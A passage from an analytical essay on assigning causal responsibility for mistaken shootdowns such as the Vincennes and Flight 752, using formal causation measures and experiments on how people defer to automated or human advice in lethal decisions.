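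The recommendations suggest further counterfactuals. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Commander-in-Chief of RAF Strike Command proposed that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should work in all failure modes. With either measure, the airmen might have learned that their IFF had failed, and could then have followed the procedures for flying without it. But the Board also found the instructions on these procedures misleading, so knowing about the fault might not have saved them.

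On the Vincennes, the "F-14" label came from a crew member. Rogers would presumably not have fired if the display had identified the track as an airliner. Crowe claimed that the "F-14" label made no difference, but he was comparing it with the earlier label, "unidentified assumed hostile". He reasoned that a captain had to treat a possible attacker as he would an F-14. Crowe may be right about that comparison, and the "F-14" label could still be a but-for cause of the shot when compared with an airliner label.

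The U.S. Department of Defense report shows that task force directives called for identifying all tracks originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction to this guidance. The guidance resembled the Patriot's broad criteria, since people had decided in advance that an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas would start with a hostile label. Narrower guidance might have removed the earlier label, on which Crowe's argument relied.

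Crowe also set aside all the crew's errors and considered what remained. Rogers would still have been fighting gunboats while an aircraft from a military airfield flew straight at him, gave off no signals that identified it and ignored his warnings. Setting aside all the errors together is better than removing them one at a time, but Crowe treated the unanswered warnings as independent of the F-14 label. The crew had addressed some of them to an Iranian F-14. Without the label they would have worded these warnings differently, so a modeller would have to work out again how the pilot would have responded. The correction may not matter much here, since Admiral Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency.

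Crowe's point about the transponder is stronger. He argued that even if Rogers had known the aircraft was sending no military code, this would have meant little, because Iranian F-4s that threatened American forces that April had sent no IFF code at all.

The closest thing to a comparison with an older system is the frigate Sides, which did not have Aegis. Its captain correctly judged the airliner no threat, but the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, so his judgement does not show that a ship with older equipment would have held its fire in the Vincennes's position.

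For the Gettysburg, a complete and correct label would have been "friendly". With working IFF and Link 16, the jets would probably have had that label, and the crew would have had no reason to shoot. If the label had stayed "unknown" but the crew had known that their IFF was failing, the jets' silence would have been much weaker evidence of an attack. That knowledge might not have restrained a captain who was expecting cruise missiles, but it would have required only an accurate report of the fault, not a repair.

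### When two sources both say "hostile"

So far each comparison has removed one factor while the others stayed in place. This method fails when two factors would each have been enough. Suppose that a crew will fire if either the computer's label or a human lookout says "hostile", and that both do. Let *L* be 1 if the label is "hostile" and 0 otherwise, let *S* be 1 if the lookout shouts "hostile", and let *F* be 1 if the crew fires. The crew's rule is then

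*F* = max(*L*, *S*).

In the actual engagement all three variables equal 1. If we set *L* to 0, the lookout's shout still makes *F* equal 1, and if we set *S* to 0, the label still does. So neither the label nor the shout was a but-for cause of the shot, even though the crew fired because of what they were told. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test largely to deal with such cases, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. The test counts a condition as a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set" of conditions that all actually held. Porter and colleagues also use this idea of a cause. The label, the crew's rule and a working launcher form one such set, because together they suffice for a shot, and the rule and launcher alone would not. The shout belongs to a similar set of its own, so the label and the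 shout are both causes.

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) relates the NESS test to two older views. John Stuart Mill regarded the whole sufficient set as the cause, whereas J. L. Mackie regarded each element of it as a cause. The test is closer to Mackie's view, which suits inquiries into responsibility because they need to examine the label and the shout separately.

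Critics object that "sufficient" is not defined. Halpern discusses an example in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for Pamela's death, which would make Claire a cause of it. Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition to the poisoning and the drinking does not make them any more sufficient, since Pamela dies whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to work.

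The same problem arises if the lookout shouts, the crew fires, and the "hostile" label appears two seconds later. The crew would have fired in response to the label even if the lookout had kept quiet, so the shout fails the but-for test. But the shout, not the label, obviously caused the shot. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one potential cause acts before the other can.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl define actual causes in a way that covers both kinds of case. Their definition has three conditions:

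1. The supposed cause and the outcome both really occurred.
2. There is some permitted change to the other variables under which the outcome depends on the supposed cause.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, so "the label was hostile and a sailor sneezed" does not qualify.

The second condition matters most. It lets us suppose, in the case of the crew with two warnings, that the lookout stayed silent. The crew then fires if the label is "hostile" and holds fire if it is not, so the label is a cause. If we instead suppose that the label was "friendly", the crew fires only if the lookout shouts, so the shout is a cause too. A further clause prevents the modeller from inventing a dependence that played no part in what actually happened.

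Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later narrowed the permitted changes, so that the modeller may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. The lookout did shout, so changing the label alone makes no difference to whether the shot is fired, but changing both the label and the shout does. The two together are therefore the cause, and each counts as part of a cause. Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense.

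The modeller needs two more variables to handle the late label, one for each warning, recording whether the crew acted on it. In this case they acted on the shout and not on the label. If we hold fixed that they did not act on the label and remove the shout, nobody fires, so the shout is a cause. Removing the label changes nothing. Without the extra variables, a late label is represented in the same way as a simultaneous one, and both warnings qualify as causes.

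Investigators therefore need to know the order of events to within seconds. On the Vincennes, a petty officer wrongly reported that the airliner was descending. He gave his last report when it was about nine miles away, as the missiles were leaving the ship. Rogers had given the order to fire a few seconds earlier, so Crowe concluded that this report had played no part in the decision. The petty officer's earlier reports could still have influenced it.

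No definition is generally accepted. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, describes dozens of variations on Pearl's approach, adds twelve of his own and recommends one. Wright rejects counterfactual accounts altogether, but *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) finds that he and Pearl both consider the NESS test to be in the right spirit and require sufficiency to be causal, not merely logical. The choice of definition matters little for most engagements, because Halpern proved that every but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of his and Pearl's definition. The definitions can disagree only where the but-for test fails.

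### Degrees of responsibility

The label and the shout are both causes, but neither was as critical as a single warning would have been. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures this difference by finding the smallest number of other changes, *k*, that would make the outcome depend on a given cause. The cause's degree of responsibility is then 1/(*k* + 1), and anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

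Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of his voters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has degree 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people must change their votes before any one vote becomes decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In the case of the crew with two warnings, we must remove one warning before the shot depends on the other, so *k* is 1 and the label and the shout each have degree 1/2.

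The total of these degrees can vary. If the crew had needed both warnings before firing, each would have had degree 1, because removing either would have prevented the shot. Requiring two warnings presumably makes mistaken shots rarer, but it doubles each source's degree when a mistake happens. If the crew fires on any one warning, a third independent source that also gave a "hostile" warning would reduce each degree to 1/3. The measure shows how critical a factor was on one occasion, so a designer cannot use it to judge whether a system is safe.

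It also requires knowing which sources were independent. The Patriot's "missile" label depended on the Tornado's IFF silence, so if the Tornado had answered, there would have been no label and no shot. The silence therefore has degree 1, as does the flight profile, which the software also needed. Someone who mistook the label and the silence for independent warnings might give each a degree of 1/2.

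The loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is a real case with several such factors. An Iranian air-defence unit shot it down near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. According to Janes (2020), the weapon was a Tor-M1, a mobile missile launcher with its own radar. The crew had moved it and failed to realign it with north. DW reports that this caused an error of 107 degrees. The airliner was coming from Tehran's international airport to the south-east, but to the crew it seemed to come from the south-west.

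The operator tried to report the track to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He classified the aircraft as a threat and fired without the authorisation he needed. According to OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors*, Iran's investigators described these events as links in a chain and held that he would not have targeted the airliner if any link had been missing. If so, every link was a but-for cause with degree 1, including the misaligned radar and the operator's decision to fire.

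Some of the links are better supported than others. The investigators wrote that the operator would not have fired if he had identified a passenger aircraft, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). A comparison with a correct label is almost bound to give that result, and it does not explain why he misidentified the aircraft. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a Canadian investigation, criticises Iran for giving no information on how he tried to distinguish an airliner from a threat. The claim about the lost message is also uncertain. Janes reports only that the centre might have noticed the alignment error, since it had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier.

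FlightGlobal reports that four other flights left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39, after the crew had moved the launcher at 04:54, and nobody fired at them. If the crew was tracking those flights, the misalignment alone seems not to have been enough to cause an attack. But Iran also claimed that the unit was on standby until 06:07, five minutes before Flight 752 left. *Command and Control Failures* calls that claim unsubstantiated. If it is true, the crew may not have been tracking the earlier flights.

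Halpern himself calls the formula he devised with Chockler naive, and considers letting the degree of responsibility fall faster as *k* rises or giving some factors more weight. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the formula depends only on the smallest group of contributors to which someone belongs, and not on how many such groups there are. It instead uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose that a shot requires an operator's decision and at least one of the two warnings. The operator's share is then 2/3, and the label and the shout have 1/6 each. These shares add up to 1, which makes them convenient for dividing causal responsibility, but they do not measure what anyone knew.

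Chockler and Halpern distinguish degree of responsibility from degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect his act to have, averaged over the situations he thinks possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

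Suppose an operator fires alone at a track that he thinks has a 5% chance of being a friendly aircraft. His shot has degree of responsibility 1 for the deaths if the aircraft is friendly, and no friendly crew dies if it isn't. His degree of blame for killing a friendly crew is therefore 0.05. If he should have known that his IFF was failing, and knowing this would have raised the chance to 40%, then his degree of blame is 0.40 when calculated from what he should have believed. Halpern notes that legal theories have used both standards, as well as what the person believed after the event, so a court would have to choose a standard before applying the formula.

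Even then, the number alone can't show whether someone acted wrongly, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the person's intentions and alternatives. An operator who thought there was a 40% chance of killing friendly forces might still have been right to fire if the alternative was a 60% chance that a missile would kill everyone in the battery.

### The probability of necessity

The definitions so far assume that we know what the crew would have done. Usually we can only estimate it. The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome which followed a factor would not have occurred without that factor. Here it is the probability that a crew who had a false label and fired would have held their fire without the label. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write it as

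PN = P(no shot if there had been no false label | false label and shot).

We can never observe this directly, since a crew that had the label cannot also have gone without it. But we can sometimes calculate it from how often crews fire in each condition. Imagine that crews fire at a friendly track in 60% of cases with a false label and in 5% of cases without one. These figures are invented. On two assumptions, the formula is

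PN = (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.60 ≈ 0.92.

Of every 60 shots fired after a false label, 55 would not have happened without it. If crews fired 60% of the time with the label and 45% without it, only a quarter of the shots would depend on the label ((0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.25). The label would still raise the rate of firing by a third, but a crew that fired would probably have done so without it.

One assumption is that the label is independent of whatever else leads crews to fire. Tian and Pearl call this exogeneity, or the absence of confounding. Combat records are unlikely to satisfy it. Suppose that, whatever the label, crews fire at a friendly track 80% of the time when under attack and 10% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that 90 of every 100 crews with a false label are under attack, compared with 10 of every 100 without one. Crews with a false label will then fire in 73% of cases, and the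 others in 17%. The formula would give about 0.77, although the true value is zero.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning false labels at random in a simulator, but the resulting rates may not apply to the crew in question. Tian and Pearl show how misleading such rates can be with an invented example in which a patient dies after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which gives a probability of necessity of only 0.125. But among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who didn't.

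Together the two sets of data give a very different answer, a probability of necessity of 1. The trial implies that 28 of the 2,000 would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these deaths, so both of the users who died would have lived without it. Simulator trials and operational records could in principle be combined in the same way for air-defence crews, but mistaken shots at friendly aircraft are so rare that the records would provide very little data.

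The other assumption is that a false label never prevents a shot. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It can fail. A crew that would have fired at an unidentified aircraft might respond to the label "anti-radiation missile" by switching off the radar that such a missile homes in on. A crew that has seen many false alarms might take a doubtful label as a sign that the system has failed again, and wait.

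Without this assumption, the two firing rates do not determine the answer. The table divides 100 imagined crews by what they would do with and without the label. In both columns, 60 crews fire with the label and 45 without it, so no experiment that measures only these rates could distinguish the two columns.

| What the crew would do | If the label never prevents a shot | If it prevents as many as possible |
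|---|---|---|
| Fire with or without the false label | 45 | 5 |
| Fire only with the label | 15 | 55 |
| Fire only without the label | 0 | 40 |
| Hold fire either way | 40 | 0 |
| Probability of necessity | 15/60 = 0.25 | 55/60 ≈ 0.92 |

The probability of necessity can therefore lie between 0.25 and about 0.92. A court cannot use these data to decide whether the crew would "more likely than not" have held fire without the label. The upper end is hard to believe, because it requires 40 crews in 100 to fire only when there is no false label. But we cannot rule it out from the firing rates alone, so we also need evidence about how crews respond to labels.

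With the 5% baseline the assumption hardly matters. The range without it is about 0.92 to 1, so the label was probably necessary either way. Tian and Pearl use this asymmetry to assess a rule of thumb in courts, which have often treated a factor as responsible when it more than doubles the risk. If there is no confounding, doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least one half, but the probability may be that high even when the risk less than doubles. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) still relies on Tian and Pearl's bounds when the data do not fix a single value.

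Someone deciding whether to field a system needs a different number, the probability of sufficiency. This is the probability that a crew who held fire without a false label would have fired with one. Under both assumptions, it is (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.58, with the 5% baseline and about 0.27 with the 45% baseline. It measures how much danger a false label adds for crews who would otherwise have made no mistake.

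Both measures treat the path from label to shot as a single step. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the measures are too crude for processes with several stages. On the Vincennes, for example, the radar data passed through several people before reaching the captain. A single rate for "crews with a false label" would combine ships where somebody checked the altitude with ships where nobody did.

### "He would have fired anyway, so the system is irrelevant"

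This argument appeals to suppliers and may also appeal to critics who think the shooter was too eager. It fails most clearly in the case of the crew with two warnings, who would have fired on either the system's label or the lookout's warning alone. If the label were irrelevant because the crew would have fired without it, the lookout's warning would be irrelevant too, and we would have to say that the crew fired for no reason.

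Whether the shot would have been fired "anyway" also depends on which label is used for comparison. Crowe may well have been right that Rogers would have fired at a track labelled "assumed hostile", but that does not mean he would have fired at one labelled "airliner". A supplier who argues that the crew would have fired at an "unknown" track has shown only that one imperfect label would have been no better than another.

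Even if each crew would probably have fired without the false label, a substantial share of the shots can still have depended on it. With the 45% baseline, and assuming that false labels never prevent shots, each crew that fired after a false label had a 75% chance of firing anyway. A court that judged each case separately on the balance of probabilities would therefore reject every claim against the supplier, and nobody would be held responsible for the 15 in every 60 shots that would not have happened without the label.

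If a crew would have fired anyway, and the case involves no overdetermination, the label did not cause the death. This matters a great deal for compensation, because a claimant normally has to prove causation, but it matters less for judging the people who wrote the criteria. If they carelessly let friendly aircraft count as missiles, they took the same risk with other people's lives whether or not this crew would have fired without the label.

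### "He would not have fired without it, so he is not to blame"

The opposite argument is attractive to shooters, and its premise, that they would not have fired without the system, is often true. But an outcome can have many but-for causes, and finding one does not remove the others. The Patriot crew almost certainly would not have fired without the label, and the Tornado would not have been hit if they had decided to wait. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, the label and the decision each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

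The argument would also excuse too much. A man who shoots his neighbour because of a rumour would not have fired without it, but we would still ask whether he should have believed it. Similarly, two operators who would not have fired without a label can differ greatly in blame. One has checked everything he could in the time he had. The other knows that the IFF is broken and that a colleague doubts the label, and he fires without asking.

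Still, if the shooter would have held fire without the label, he was probably not looking for a pretext, and his mistake was to trust the label. We then have to ask whether that trust was reasonable. The dispute over the Vincennes's air-warfare adviser raised the same question. Crist blamed him for passing on the petty officer's reports unchecked, whereas Crowe thought that nobody can double-check every report in the heat of battle. They could have agreed on what the adviser would have done without those reports and still disagreed about what he should have checked.

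## Experiments on automated advice, decisions to shoot and blame

A shooter who would have held fire without the label still has to explain why he trusted it. Psychologists can measure how many people follow deliberately wrong advice, though no experiment can show whether one crew's trust was reasonable. They have tested students, police officers and military cadets, with very different results.

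People can trust automated advice too much or too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) divide automation bias into errors of commission, acting on wrong guidance, and errors of omission, failing to act because the automation raised no alert. A crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft because the system mislabelled it as hostile makes an error of commission. People show algorithm aversion when they reject automated advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the advice is more reliable.

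Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. According to the official report, Aegis recorded the altitude and transponder code correctly but made no identification that the crew could have rejected.

### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants run a simulated drone mission with a robot as adviser. Each participant saw eight greyscale pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant chose again, then either fired a missile or withdrew. Participants were not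 told whether their choices were right.

The robot's advice was worthless because the researchers had programmed it to disagree with participants in half of the 12 rounds, whether or not they were right. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

The first experiment had 135 participants from a university. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification of the target 58.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. In 61.9% of disagreements they acted against their first judgement, either firing at people they had taken for civilians or sparing people they had taken for enemies. Their first identifications were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy was 53.8%, little better than chance.

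In the second experiment, 423 online participants reversed themselves even more often, changing 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance and manner made little difference. A talking humanoid changed people's minds in 67.9% of disagreements. A machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box, which is much more like a battery operator's adviser, did so in 65.1%.

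The participants did not follow the robot blindly. Those who kept their first choice when the robot disagreed had been more confident in that choice (about 66 out of 100) than those who switched (about 49). Participants were also less likely to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which Holbrook and colleagues attribute to reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. A defender may be less reluctant, since he could die if he holds fire.

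It is less clear that the participants were unreasonable. In the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and switching is sensible for someone who believes that. They also had little chance of discovering that the robot was less reliable than they thought. A person who is right 72% of the time, paired with a robot that is right 90% of the time, should expect about four disagreements in 12 rounds. The participants had six, and most people would not notice so small a difference. They trusted the robot far more than it deserved, but their mistake was mostly to assume at the start that a machine would be better at this than they were.

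The researchers did not include a human adviser, so they could not tell how much of the effect was due to the adviser being a machine.

### Police officers with wrong information from a dispatcher

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested the effect of wrong information from a human source. He put about 300 serving officers through a firearms simulator, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020). Force Science News' *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* reports that the officers came from 18 agencies and had served for 11 years on average. All heard a recorded call about a possible trespasser peering into the windows of a house. Some then heard an update that the man "appears to be holding a gun", others heard that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone, and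 a control group of 100 heard no update.

On the screen, a man matching the description stood with his hands in his jacket pocket. For about half of the officers, he suddenly pulled out a phone and pointed it at them. Among these officers, 28% of those who had heard no update shot him, compared with 62% of those who had heard about a gun and 6% of those who had heard about a phone.

Because Taylor assigned the updates at random, we can put his rates directly into the formula for the probability of necessity, if we assume that the gun update never prevented a shot. The chance that a shot fired after that update depended on it is about 55% if the alternative was no update, and about 90% if the alternative was the correct update. These figures are rough because only about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so the 6% represents about three people. But the gap between 6% and 62% is much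 too large to be due to chance.

Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, in which people short of time hold on to their first understanding of an event and overlook signs that contradict it. He rejects the theory that officers simply err on the side of their own safety. If they did, the officers who expected a phone would have shot nearly as often as the rest.

The other half of the officers saw the man draw a gun, and all of them shot him regardless of what they had heard. Taylor had the impression that those expecting a phone fired much later, although he did not test this formally. If he is right, a false "friendly" label could be deadly too, because it would delay a crew that needed to fire.

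People therefore defer to wrong information from other people as well as from machines. The officers could see the man, but the dispatcher's words still changed what many of them thought they saw. The same thing may have happened with the altitude reports on the Vincennes.

### Cadets with human and machine advisers

Two recent experiments with future officers compared machine advice with human advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given to the public. Each person made an identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education.

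The researchers had set out two competing predictions. Cadets might defer to machines more than civilians do, because officers expect to fight at high speed and may know little about how AI fails, or they might defer less, because West Point teaches all its students about military technology and its responsible use. The results fit the second prediction better, as the cadets were less prone to automation bias and their trust in the algorithm matched its reliability more closely.

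Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely reason but acknowledge they can't prove it. People who choose West Point may have differed from the public before they arrived. The cadets also volunteered for the survey, and fewer than half of the 529 whom the course director contacted completed it. They had little experience of command. No one's life depended on their answers, and the typical cadet finished in 12 minutes.

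In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets spent three months working through command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant, who helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. Now familiar with their assistant, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. After they made a first choice, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths.

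The advice changed the judgement of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human assistant, just under half of each group. The assistants then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their judgement again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with the judgement they had started with.

With groups of this size, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between robots and humans. It also had no group that chose again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers because they were asked twice. The study is still useful because the advice contained no new facts, so an adviser can apparently change how an officer weighs lives, as well as what he believes about a target. A label such as "missile" conveys only a supposed fact, but some decision-support systems also recommend an action, and a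 recommendation to fire implies a view about how much risk to accept.

### The human share of a decision

Experimenters can count reversals only if the person first makes a judgement without advice. A battery operator makes no such judgement, because the label is on his screen from the start. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, devised a measure that requires only a record of what the system advised and what the person did. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the automation's output is known.

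They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a variable *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let *Y* be the system's label, *X* the person's choice and *Z* the final action. When the person has the last word, *Z* depends only on *X*, and the human share is

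Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*) = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*).

Here *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about the action for someone who knows the label, and *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the joint entropy of the choice and the label.

Suppose that the label says "threat" half the time, and that an operator fires in 90% of those cases and in 10% of the others. Overall he fires half the time, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once we know the label, we can predict his action with 90% confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is

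−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits.

His share is 0.469/1, or about 0.47. The share is 0 for an operator who always follows the label and 1 for one whose decisions are unrelated to it.

The share differs from the fraction of decisions in which the operator departed from the label. This operator departed from it in one case out of ten, and his share is nearly half. If he departed in one case out of a hundred, his share would be about 0.08. The share also does not measure good judgement. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 1. The score would be 0 if he always did the opposite of what the label suggested, because his every action could still be predicted from the label.

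Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that finds and classifies targets but always lets a human overrule it. They calculate that the human share can still be small, because a sensible person will nearly always follow a system that is much better at telling targets from other objects. They conclude that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading, because a person may have full authority over the weapon yet add almost nothing to what it does.

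The ResQu share and the degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), can differ sharply for the same operator, because the share describes his whole pattern of choices and the degree describes one shot. If he follows every label, his degree of responsibility for a particular mistaken shot is 1, but his ResQu share is 0.

### Measured and self-reported shares

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on students who played the part of a factory inspector. In each round a student saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it came from a set of mostly shorter ones (intact items) or mostly longer ones (defective items). A classification system advised the student by showing a red square for defective or a green square for intact. The accurate system marked 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones red, while the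 less accurate system marked 69% and 31% red. The researchers also varied how much the two sets of rectangles overlapped in length, to control how well the students could judge without help.

Sixty students took part in the first experiment. Another 30 took part in a second, all with the harder rectangles. The second experiment added an accurate system with a much lower threshold for raising an alarm, which caught 99.6% of defective items but also marked 65% of intact ones red. The theoretical share in the table is the share a perfectly rational person would have if they knew how good the system was. For the self-reported share, students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

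| Student's own ability | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Self-reported (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, low alarm threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

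The theory predicts the order of the measured shares well, with a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, but the values are not always close. Students with low ability and an accurate system should have followed it almost every time, yet their measured share was more than three times the theoretical one. They would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square.

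These students trusted the system too little, whereas Holbrook's participants trusted the robot too much. The most likely explanation is how each group judged its own ability. Douer and Meyer found that the weaker students overestimated theirs, and Holbrook's participants rated the robot above themselves. The students also learned after every round whether they had been right, and they practised for 50 rounds with each system before the researchers began measuring. Automation bias seems to depend on how people think their own ability compares with the machine's, so no single rate of deference will apply to every crew.

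The system with the low alarm threshold resembles the Patriot, which had broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. Its designers would rather raise many false alarms than miss one real defect, and only about half of its red signals were correct. When such a system raises an alarm, a rational user should rely mainly on his own judgement, and the students did. But they could look at the rectangle themselves and had seen many false alarms, whereas the Patriot crew had no independent view of the aircraft and their training had not prepared them for false alarms.

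The correlation between the students' own estimates and their measured shares was 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judge their contribution quite accurately, though a seven-point scale can show only that people rank the conditions correctly. The estimates also depended more on how good a student thought the system was than on how much he had actually contributed. An operator's testimony to an inquiry that he relied on the computer therefore calls for caution, because it may partly reflect his opinion of the computer.

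### A share of zero and the power to refuse

An operator who always follows the label has a share of 0, but he may still be to blame, because he could have refused to fire each time. The measure describes the pattern of his choices and leaves out his alternatives. One operator may follow every label because he has nothing else to go on, while another may have a working radio and a colleague who doubts the label but never consult either. Both have a share of 0, but few people would blame them equally.

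Douer and Meyer point out that the law may hold someone fully liable for an outcome to which he contributed very little. A share near 0 is better evidence about the people who designed the arrangement. If they gave a person the final decision but no way to make it independently, they should not have relied on him to catch the system's errors.

There is also a technical obstacle to using the share in an inquiry. Entropy describes a distribution, and a single shot has none. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose separate measures for a single past event. The first compares three sets of probabilities that a rational person would assign to what the object might be: *a*, using all the information he had; *s*, using only the system's information; and *h*, using only his own. If *D* is a standard measure of the distance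 between two sets of probabilities, his share in the information is

*D*(*a*,*s*) / [*D*(*a*,*s*) + *D*(*a*,*h*)].

If his own observations added nothing, *a* equals *s* and his share is 0.

The second measure is how well the operator used the information. It divides *e* raised to the expected utility of the action he chose by *e* raised to the expected utility of the best action available, so an operator who chose the best action scores 1. If holding fire had an expected utility of −2 and firing −3, an operator who fired would score *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37.

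Together these measures answer the objection better than the average share does, because an operator can have a share of 0 in the information and still have acted unreasonably on it. But the reasonableness score has two weaknesses. It depends on the unit of utility, so multiplying both utilities by ten changes the same decision's score from 0.37 to about 0.00005. It is also based only on the information that the person had at the time, so it would not reflect a failure to check, such as the one for which General Crist censured the Vincennes's air-warfare adviser.

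### How observers divide blame

The students also rated how far another person would remain responsible when using each system. With the less accurate system, the average rating in the first experiment was 5.9 out of 7. With the accurate system, it was 5.0 among the stronger students and 4.3 among the weaker ones. People therefore seem to hold a user less responsible when the system is more accurate, but not in proportion to the user's contribution. The theoretical share for weaker students using the accurate system was only 12%, yet their average rating was above the middle of the scale. These ratings were about sorting factory items, and people may judge responsibility for deaths differently.

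*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues on blame for a lethal decision. Participants read about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. In different versions, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent either launched the strike or cancelled it. Participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either decision.

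This is surprising, because people usually judge harmful actions more severely than harmful failures to act. According to Tossell and colleagues, people generally blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction. The strike story may be different because a pilot belongs to a chain of command. Readers may think that his superiors share the blame if he launches the strike but not if he cancels it. A battery operator who expected to be judged this way would have a reason to fire on a doubtful label, since he would risk more blame by wrongly holding fire than by wrongly firing.

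That inference is uncertain. In the story, the pilot or the machine has information about the child when making the decision, and nobody acts on a machine's mistaken advice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how observers would divide blame among an operator, the system that misled him and the commander who told him to trust it.

Other experiments comparing humans and machines have had mixed results. *Low-rank human-like agents* cites one in which participants held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. In another it cites, participants judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it and assigned more blame to the designers. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* finds no consistent conclusion in the research. A defence lawyer could not safely predict that a jury would blame an operator less because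 a computer had advised him, and whether he deserves less blame is a separate question.

### From the laboratory to the crew

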